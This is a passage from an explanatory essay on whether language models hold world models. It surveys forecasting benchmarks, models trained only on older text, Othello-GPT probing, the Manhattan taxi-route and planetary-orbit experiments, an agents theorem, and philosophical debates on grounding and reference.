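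He would find it harder to accept results about things that don't talk. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas worked better in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding papers, and it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 later pairs. On a set of questions about language processing it scored 64%, against 49% for human experts. Leading models without the fine-tuning did no better than chance, so in this case reading the literature was not enough, and the model had to learn from the results of earlier comparisons.

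Models look less capable on SciPredict, a harder test with 405 questions from recent physics, chemistry and biology. They answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which results were predictable. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they considered unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered easiest. The models' accuracy was much the same however confident they were, so their confidence didn't indicate when they were likely to be wrong, which is close to Sutton's complaint.

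### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

Checks for memorised answers can miss some of them, so some researchers train models from scratch on text written before a chosen date. Such a model can't have memorised what happened afterwards. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995 to avoid lookahead bias, where a model asked to predict share prices from old news, for example, may instead recall what the prices did. The narrow period also avoids confusing older and newer meanings of phrases such as "running a program", which once meant organising an event.

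*DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion weights and about 100 billion tokens of training text. The developers also made each model's post-training examples from documents of the matching year, because ordinary examples would have included later knowledge. Other models use older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that scanned books can contain modern text. For example, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the words "Digitized by Google".

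So far, models trained only on text from before the events they predict have been more useful for checking other results than for forecasting. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) used such models to predict stock returns from financial news and found that lookahead bias had only a modest effect, though the effect can vary with the model and the task. At least in that case, ordinary models' success did not come mostly from memory of what happened. Because the chronologically consistent models are small and trained on little text, their failures are weaker evidence than their successes. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) treats the results of its model, trained on no text later than 1999, as a conservative lower bound.

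### What follows from an action

None of these tests requires the model to predict how an action would change the outcome, as a world model in the strict sense does. A forecaster may know that a recession is likely without knowing whether a tax cut would prevent it.

Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, come closer. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best people. He also points out that a conditional forecast may not give the effect of the action, since voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already failing. The hospital records have the same problem.

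The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, whereas no one can rerun an election with a different winner. Simpler artificial worlds already provide many results of this kind.

In 2024 Ruoyao Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of situations in 31 text games, together with an action such as putting a pot on a stove, and asked for the new situation. At best it got 59.9% of the changes right. At that rate, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model did worst on changes that happen without further action by the player, such as water coming to the boil. GPT-4 is now old, and later work shows that training on recorded actions and their results helps a great deal. In *From Word to World*, from December 2025, models with only 7 or 8 billion weights predicted single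 steps almost perfectly in simple household and laboratory games after such training.

Computer programs are a more useful world of this kind. In September 2025 Meta released Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights. Meta trained it partly on records of Python programs running, which list the value of every variable after each line. If x is 4 and the next line is x = x * 3, the record continues with x equal to 12. The training data also included long records of an agent's commands to a computer and the computer's responses. Like the program output in a tutorial, the tokens that follow each action are ground truth about what the action did.

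That does not cover robotics, where Sutton expects the real difficulty. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube towards a goal, past an object it must not touch. A language model receives a description in words and gives probabilities for twelve possible endings. The result also depends on friction, delays and small position errors, which the description leaves out. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these to get the exact frequency of each ending.

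After training on 399 such situations, a model with 1.5 billion weights estimated the chance of an accident in new layouts with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Within this narrow task, it predicted what would follow from each push, which Sutton says a language model can't do. But it had learned from the simulator's results rather than from human writing, and a tiny network given the same measurements as numbers did equally well. When the researchers varied the distance to the edge of the table instead, the model was hardly more accurate than if it had made the same guess every time.

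Shi and colleagues then continued the training with comparisons. A judge saw two possible endings and said which was closer to what had happened, and training raised the probability of that ending relative to the other. Developers often train models on preferences between pairs of answers in much the same way. The judge was always truthful, but the training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto endings that did not occur in any of the 80 runs.

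A simpler case shows why. Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. When the cube goes left, "left" beats "middle", but when it goes right, "middle" beats "left" because it is closer. So "middle" wins half its comparisons with "left", and likewise half its comparisons with "right". "Left" and "right" also beat each other half the time. All three have equal records, so the best fit gives each a probability of one third, even though the cube never ends up in the middle. More comparisons can't correct this, because every comparison was already accurate. They provide ground truth about which description was closer, but learning the probabilities requires ground truth about how often each ending occurs.

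Training directly on the endings caused no such shift, and neither did a calculation that took the judge's rule into account. The practical harm depended on which endings received the misplaced probability. Much of it went to accidents, so the system wrongly refused a safe push in about 13% of situations, up from under 2%. When four physically impossible endings were removed from the list, the shift was almost as large but the average loss was small. These results come from one small model and one task, and the training lacked the usual constraint that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point.

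### Being changed by a failed prediction

Sutton's claim is therefore false if taken literally. Language models predict elections, prices and laboratory results that they have not read about, often as well as the best people. With suitable training, they can also predict the effects of actions in simple environments. Base models beat the neuroscientists on BrainBench, so this ability does not come only from search tools or later training.

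But Sutton does not count a correct answer as a prediction in the substantive sense unless the model changes when the outcome differs from what it predicted. Most of the systems in the tournaments do not meet this condition, since any improvement comes from their developers. The models trained on resolved questions did change, but they learned from a fixed collection of past events and then stopped learning.

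In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that comes much closer. Every evening it produces about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The following evening, a program looks up the outcomes, computes a Brier score for each forecast, and updates the model's weights. The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion weights this way for eight days. They then tested every daily version on the same 500 new questions, and the later versions were generally more accurate and better calibrated.

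In this system, unexpected outcomes do change the model, and for eight days it was corrected daily against real events. So a language model can, in principle, learn from its own failed forecasts. But eight days is a short time, and the system discards the roughly 36% of questions whose answers it can't find by the next evening. An agent that learned only in this way would never find out whether its forecasts for next year were any good.

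The model's forecasts also don't affect the events they predict, so the model is in the same position toward those events as the woman watching the street from her window. Its searches are actions, and it learns which ones lead to good predictions, but the temperature in Dallas is the same whatever probability it gives.

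## Evidence of world models inside language models

A correct forecast doesn't show how a network arrived at it, so Sutton's critics often point to studies that found a model of the world inside networks trained only to predict the next token. If the critics are right, premise 4 is false. But "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions uses ranging from learned simulators to video generators, and researchers who study language models use the term in at least three senses.

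A taxi driver's knowledge can illustrate three kinds of representation. If she knows which corner she has just reached, she has a representation of the current state. If she knows that Harlem is north of Wall Street, she has a map of stable facts. If she knows that turning left here will bring her to Fifth Avenue, she has a model of what an action leads to. This third kind is a world model in the strict sense, and Sutton says language models lack it. She could have one kind without the others, for example if she had memorised an atlas but didn't know where she was.

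### Probes and interventions

At each of its layers, a network represents every token by a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small program that learns to read something from these numbers. A linear probe for latitude, for example, computes

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations after the network has read a place name. Researchers fit the numbers w₁, w₂, … and b on some places and then test the probe on others. If it does well, the activations contain information about latitude.

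A powerful probe could work out a chess position from a network's activations even if the network never did, because activations after a list of moves contain traces of those moves. Researchers partly control for this by fitting the same probe to an untrained network, whose activations contain the traces too. But even in a trained network, a probe can find information that doesn't affect the output.

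Interventions address this weakness. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, then lets the network finish its computation. If the network uses the information, its output should change as if the world had changed to match the new reading.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show the current position, because a disc may have changed colour many times since a player placed it.

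In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small language models only on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each square. They didn't give the models the rules or any information about the board. One model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. The first model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93% for an untrained model. Memory can't explain this success, because another model trained without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5 still made an illegal top choice only 0.02% of the time.

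They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games, compared with about 25% for an untrained network.

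To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for instance from white to black. They compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's top predictions were therefore almost all legal even on boards that did not occur in its training games.

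A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white, so the same activations mean black on one turn and white on the next. When Nanda and colleagues probed for "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right, which suggests that a failed probe may only mean the researchers looked for the wrong variable. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

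These results are excellent evidence that the network represents the current state of the board, which is how they are usually read. They also support something closer to the strict sense. To represent the board correctly after E6, the network has to compute how that move changes the other discs, and Nanda and colleagues found that the activations also record which discs the latest move flipped. A researcher could add different legal moves to the same opening and read the resulting boards with the probe, which would amount to predicting what each move leads to. The moves determine the board completely, so Othello also has no hidden causes like the severity of illness in the hospital records. However, the network was trained only to continue games, so its training did not require it to compare moves in this way.

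### One rule or many?

Othello has a single rule for flipping discs that applies everywhere on the board, but the network's method seems much messier. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read from its activations. Late in a game almost every empty square is a legal move, so simple shortcuts may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predicted moves at that stage, which suggests that it used both the board and the shortcuts.

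*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors, presents evidence that the network computes the board from many separate rules, each covering a small area. For instance, one neuron responded when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied, and it marked the discs next to A4 as the opponent's. It did not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single general rule, but they thought it unlikely.

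This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the activations still represent the board and that representation still affects the moves. But a network with a separate rule for each corner would have to learn the new squares of a 10 × 10 board from scratch, while someone who understands the flipping rule could already play on it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and found the board layout encoded in each. The finding therefore isn't limited to one small network, but it doesn't show what such models learn from ordinary text.

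### Places, dates and true statements

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world in Llama-2, a family of base models from Meta. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the models and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. The probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in the locations of places it had not been fitted on. The same method explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out. It explained only 36% of the variation in location for places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

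Some of the geography might have come from the probe rather than the network. If the network recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could still learn each country's location from the examples and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with whole countries left out. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing would score 50%. Leaving out a country raised the error from 7% to 16%. The probe generally put the missing country in the right direction but not the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider only weak evidence that the network itself represents space. For probes that predicted dates, leaving out whole centuries made almost no difference.

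"Language Models Represent Space and Time" describes the coordinates it finds inside models as a basic ingredient of a world model but not "a dynamic causal world model in their own right". The coordinates map stable facts and can't be used to predict what anyone's action will lead to.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed more clearly that a commercial model uses such facts. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a pattern of activations for Texas, although the sentence never named the state. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

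Networks also seem to represent whether a statement is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave language models simple statements, such as that a city is in a particular country. In sufficiently large models, a linear probe found a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones, and shifting the activations along that direction changed whether the model treated a statement as true. They also used negated statements, including ones like "Paris is not in Japan", which help distinguish truth from likelihood because they are true but people rarely write them.

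Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why a model trained with log loss, which rewards predicting what people write, would form a representation of truth. The documents about Australia can illustrate it. Of the 70 documents that name Canberra as the capital, 60 are atlases, so such a document has an 86% chance of being an atlas. A document that names Sydney can't be an atlas. A model that has registered the mistake can therefore assign more probability to other mistakes later in the same document, such as Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, which lowers its loss on those tokens.

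Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned much later to separate true statements from false ones, which reduced its loss further. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. If this is how models come to represent the difference between true and false statements, that representation reflects what reliable writers agree on, even when those writers are wrong, as most doctors once were about the cause of stomach ulcers.

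### Representing uncertainty

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board position. Most text leaves its reader less certain about the situation behind it, so a good predictor has to track several possibilities.

Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, and you don't know which. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 50%. If the first toss is heads, the probability that it was coin A goes from 0.5 to

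0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

and after a second head it is 0.76. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.81. The best predictions of the visible tosses come from keeping a probability for each hidden possibility and updating it after every toss.

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether networks track the hidden state of the process that generates their data. They trained a small network on symbols from a machine with three hidden states that could change state at each step. The best predictor of these symbols would assign a probability to each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point inside a triangle. Plotting the points for every possible string of symbols produces an intricate fractal. A linear projection of the network's activations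 closely reproduced this fractal, and the match was better when the loss was lower.

In another of their machines, some sets of probabilities lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions further ahead. The researchers found that the network's activations distinguished these sets too, once they combined activations from its layers. Training the network to predict one token at a time had therefore given it information about later tokens as well. This is strong evidence that the network represents the machine's current state, including uncertainty about it. It is not evidence about actions, because the network only received the machine's output.

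### The taxi routes

The results so far suggest that a network that predicts well usually has a good model of what produced its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers' tests of this were too easy to pass, particularly those that measured how often a model's next move is legal. In a game of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until every column is full, a program that picked columns at random without seeing the board would still make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

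Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, with about 4,600 intersections and 9,800 streets. They turned the start and end points of real taxi rides into lists of directions such as "north, east, east" and trained three networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and the third from random wandering. Almost every turn the networks chose was possible. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases, and a linear probe could read the taxi's position in more than 90% of cases for all three networks.

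The researchers then applied two harder tests. The first used pairs of routes that had reached the same corner and had the same destination. The same continuations should be possible after both routes, so the researchers scored how closely a network's continuations agreed, with 1 as a perfect score. In the second test, they introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones chosen at random, and counted how many rides still reached the destination by real streets.

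| Trained on | Rides | Same-corner score | Valid rides, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 91 million | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the best network's routes. They started from the real intersections and added a nonexistent street only when a generated route required one. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and many that would need bridges to cross others. Random errors could not account for this, because a map drawn from correct routes with the same number of random errors added looked much more like Manhattan.

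For two years this was perhaps the best evidence against world models in networks that predict sequences. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the network trained on random wandering. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from these activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the represented position to an intersection one turn from the destination, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from there in 93% of 200 trials, and it never chose that turn without the edit. They also fitted a probe to predict which intersection each turn would lead to, and it was right for 89% of turns at intersections it had not been fitted on.

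Beckmann and colleagues traced the strange map implied by the routes to the network failing to keep track of its position. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's pattern can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same possible turns have similar patterns. When the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of long rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

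The failures in the same-corner test were also less of a problem than they had seemed. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in all of them, including the 94 that failed the test, the network represented both routes as ending at the same corner. Those 94 pairs failed because the network lost track of its location later in the ride.

This is some of the best evidence for a world model in the strict sense, since a street map is largely a list of where each turn leads. But it applies only to the network trained on random wandering. In the other two networks, the researchers could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections, and the probe for where a turn leads was right less than a quarter of the time. The quantity of data is unlikely to be the only reason, because the network trained under varying traffic saw ten times as many rides as the one trained on plain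 shortest routes and did no better. Rides that always follow the best route rarely show where the other streets go.

Experiments with Othello gave a similar result. When Vafa and colleagues applied similar tests to the networks of Li and colleagues, the one trained on random games passed and the one trained on championship games did badly, though it had also seen far fewer games. This supports Sutton's emphasis on trial and error, although the network learned from records of random moves rather than by trying moves itself. Most human writing records people pursuing goals, so text may be a poor source of information about the effects of actions that sensible people avoid.

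### Planetary orbits

Another test is whether a network that predicts events well has found the law behind them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted new systems almost perfectly.

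They then trained the network further on a few examples of the force on a planet, expecting these to be enough if it had already found Newton's law. It predicted the force poorly. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions and got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law when applied to predictions from a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

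Vafa and colleagues tested Othello in a similar way. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network pretrained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than one with no pretraining. The pretrained network tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves. Pretraining still helped with more natural questions. The pretrained network correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network without pretraining.

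Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure with the planets was partly due to how the data were presented. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added small random errors to the inputs during training so that the network's own errors wouldn't build up.

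They then varied how many past positions the network could see. By Newton's law, two are enough, because

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, Δt is a short time, and GM is the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line and the last bends it towards the sun. In a network that saw only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly. In a network that saw a hundred, the probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. The network with more positions was in effect fitting an ellipse, as Kepler had, and it also made the better predictions.

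This matters for the strict sense of "world model". If a rocket pushed the planet, its old positions would not lie on its new orbit, so continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong answer. A calculation from the two latest positions and the force would soon be right again. The experiments included no such pushes, and training on undisturbed orbits favoured continuing the ellipse. Liu and colleagues also probed the network's activations without editing them, so they showed that the force could be read from the activations but not that the network calculated with it.

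### Larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks in artificial worlds or from language models now several generations old. Outsiders usually can't read or edit the activations of large commercial models, so most tests of those models look only at behaviour.

Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the law was among the stable facts they had learned, but they failed to recognise where it applied.

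In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues found something similar using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on a measure where a perfect solver would score 1. GPT-4 is too old for this result to show what current models can do, but the test shows that a model can answer correctly even when its representation of the situation is inconsistent.

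Michael Lepori and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can learn a representation from text in their input and still fail to use it when a task requires it. Beckmann and colleagues therefore prefer to ask which parts of an environment a network represents, and when it manages to use them, rather than whether it "has" a world model.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Another argument can be made without access to the activations. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. They use "world model" in this strict sense, and distinguish it from the representations of state that Li and colleagues and Gurnee and Tegmark found.

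The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. One asks it to choose between making the door open at most 30 times in 100 presses and making it open more than 30 times. If the robot is good at reaching its goals, its choice shows whether the chance of opening is above or below about 30%. Repeating the question with other numbers narrows down the probability, and one can do the same for every action in every situation. The error in the recovered probability is at most

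√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent. If P is 0.5 and n is 101, the error is then at most 0.075, and longer goals reduce it further.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation and randomness. The original result also doesn't hold for an agent that only has to succeed at the next step, because the probabilities can't be worked out from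 its choices. For example, it would choose the door most likely to open whether the chance was 90% or 30%.

A base model predicts text and has no set of goals that it reliably reaches, so it doesn't meet these conditions. It predicts only one token at a time, but it still differs somewhat from the agent in the exception. That agent reveals only which action it prefers, while a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. If a text describes someone pressing the button, the model's probability for "the door opened" is an estimate of what follows from the action, though hidden causes may bias it. The theorem therefore neither implies that a base model has a world model nor rules one out.

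The theorem by Richens and colleagues is more relevant to a language model that works as an agent, for instance by running code and correcting its errors over many steps. The better such an agent becomes at reaching varied and distant goals in an environment, the harder it is to argue that it has no model of what its actions do there. The guarantee doesn't cover environments where the agent is incompetent. Real agents don't meet the theorem's standard exactly, but Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals, in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The theorem also can't show how much an agent learned from text and how much it learned by acting, because the proof starts from the finished policy.

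## Whether an internal world model answers the objection

Many defenders of language models rely on some version of Patel's claim that a system could emulate internet text only by building a world model. The full argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A network can predict text well only if it has a model of what the text describes.
2. Researchers have found such models inside networks.
3. So these networks have learned about the world, and not only about text.
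4. So it does not matter that they have never had direct contact with the world.

Experiments can test the first two claims. The other two also depend on what counts as learning about something and on what contact with the world is good for.

### From good prediction to knowledge

The words "only if" are too strong. The taxi network trained on shortest routes nearly always found the best route, even though researchers could not find an accurate map of Manhattan in its activations.

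A safer claim is that a model of the situation makes prediction more efficient. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that people can describe the same state of the world in many ways, so a network can predict more efficiently by recognising the state behind the descriptions. Suppose some text covers 1,000 situations, describes each in 100 different ways, and follows each description with answers to 50 questions. A network that memorises every combination has to store 1,000 × 100 × 50 = 5 million answers. A network that first identifies the situation needs 100,000 links from descriptions to situations and 50,000 from situations to answers, or 150,000 in all. If the text described each situation in only one way, the network would save nothing. The benefit of building a model therefore depends on how varied the text is.

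Researchers have found such models in several small networks, and for particular facts in large ones, such as the link from Dallas to Texas. But an accurate internal state doesn't always show that a system has learned anything. A clock stopped at ten past four is right at that time, but it would show the same time at noon. By contrast, the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia helped to cause a network's representation of it, as it does when a person learns the capital from an atlas. If Australia had built its parliament in Sydney, the atlases would have said so, and training would have produced a different network.

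Sutton replies that the network is only copying people who have models of the world. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give a reason to think a learner can recover a model by copying. They say one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Human concepts likewise produced human writing, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing. They also mention a mathematical result that sometimes lets one reconstruct a whole system from a record of a single quantity. A pendulum's state, for instance, consists of its angle and speed. One can work out the speed from a record of only the angle at each moment, because the angle changes more between entries when the pendulum swings faster.

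People's ideas about Australia depend largely on Australia, so a network that has recovered those ideas has learned about Australia too. Sutton's reply identifies where the network's model came from without showing that the network lacks one.

Researchers call a pattern of activations "Texas" or "latitude" because they already know some geography, and the pattern may represent Texas only to them, and not to the model.

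### Ground truth and grounding

That doubt concerns grounding, which is easy to confuse with ground truth. Ground truth is the outcome used to check a prediction. Grounding is the connection between a word, or an internal state, and what it stands for. A clerk who guesses each number in an unlabelled column and then uncovers it gets ground truth on every line, even if he doesn't know the numbers are tide heights. A schoolboy who repeats a rumour about Julius Caesar is talking about Caesar, though he has checked nothing. Sutton himself distinguished the two in 2001, when he described a robot whose knowledge of chairs was grounded but not verifiable.

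In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols inside a program could mean anything apart from the meaning people read into them. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations that let a system recognise and sort objects. His *Language writ large* (2025) argues that language models have no such connection, and suggests that regularities in language itself, at a very large scale, may explain some of their success.

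In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument with an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, though it has never seen anything they write about. Then it cuts the cable and answers each of them in the other's place. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if, for example, an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. They concluded that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

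Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current language models often answer such questions plausibly. These models have read far more than two people's messages. But a good answer about catapults doesn't settle whether the word "coconut" means anything to the octopus. As Piantadosi and Hill describe the problem, the octopus's skill with the word would not help it pick out a coconut.

### What connects words to things

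Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning doesn't generally come from reference to objects. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on what stamps look like. If a country made its stamps out of glass, or tracked them entirely online, we would still recognise them as stamps because people pay for them to have letters delivered. Philosophers call a word's links with other concepts, such as payment and letters in this case, its conceptual role, and text contains plenty of evidence about these links. By this standard, the octopus knows a good deal of what "coconut" means, though it lacks some parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

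The reply works well for "justice" but doesn't explain how words refer to things. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, another planet is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both associate the same ideas with the word "water", but they are talking about different liquids. Conceptual role can't account for that difference, so something else must.

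A few examples may be enough to add the missing connection. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour words paired with the numerical codes computers use for those colours, and it could then produce good codes for other colour words. It had apparently learned from text how the colours relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to map those relations onto the codes. But the codes are also text, so the experiment only imitates a connection to things people can see.

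*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that what a word refers to depends on the word's history. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. But a student called Luke who texts the same sentence to a friend has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's sentence is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though this mistake is the only thing Luke has ever read about him, because Luke picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

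A language model also gets the name from such people, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the question is whether the model belongs to our linguistic community. They see some reason to think it does, since it uses language much as we do, but they don't claim to have proved it.

Even if they are right, reference does little to answer Sutton's objection. Luke's sentence can be false only because it is about Peano, so reference makes error possible. But Luke could use the name correctly for the rest of his life without discovering his error.

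For Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information. This requires more than a word having the right history. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because nothing selected smoke for that purpose. Some cells in the brain's visual system represent edges because evolution selected them for detecting edges, and they misrepresent when they fire without an edge in view.

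They argue that language models can meet both conditions. The information reaches a model through human writers, much as most people learn about enriched uranium without encountering it. Selection happens in post-training, when developers reward factually accurate answers and so favour internal states that track the facts. More tentatively, they suggest that pretraining may sometimes be enough. In the Othello experiments, for example, keeping track of the board helped the network predict moves.

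The argument from post-training is weakest where people judge whether answers are accurate. If raters believe that stress causes stomach ulcers, they will reward the answer "stress", and training will favour states that track what raters believe. Training against a proof checker or the outcomes of real events fits the theory better, because the reward depends much less on anyone's opinion.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of their blog post summarising the view objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that such a controller may represent the temperature it regulates, because they don't claim that representation requires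 a mind or understanding.

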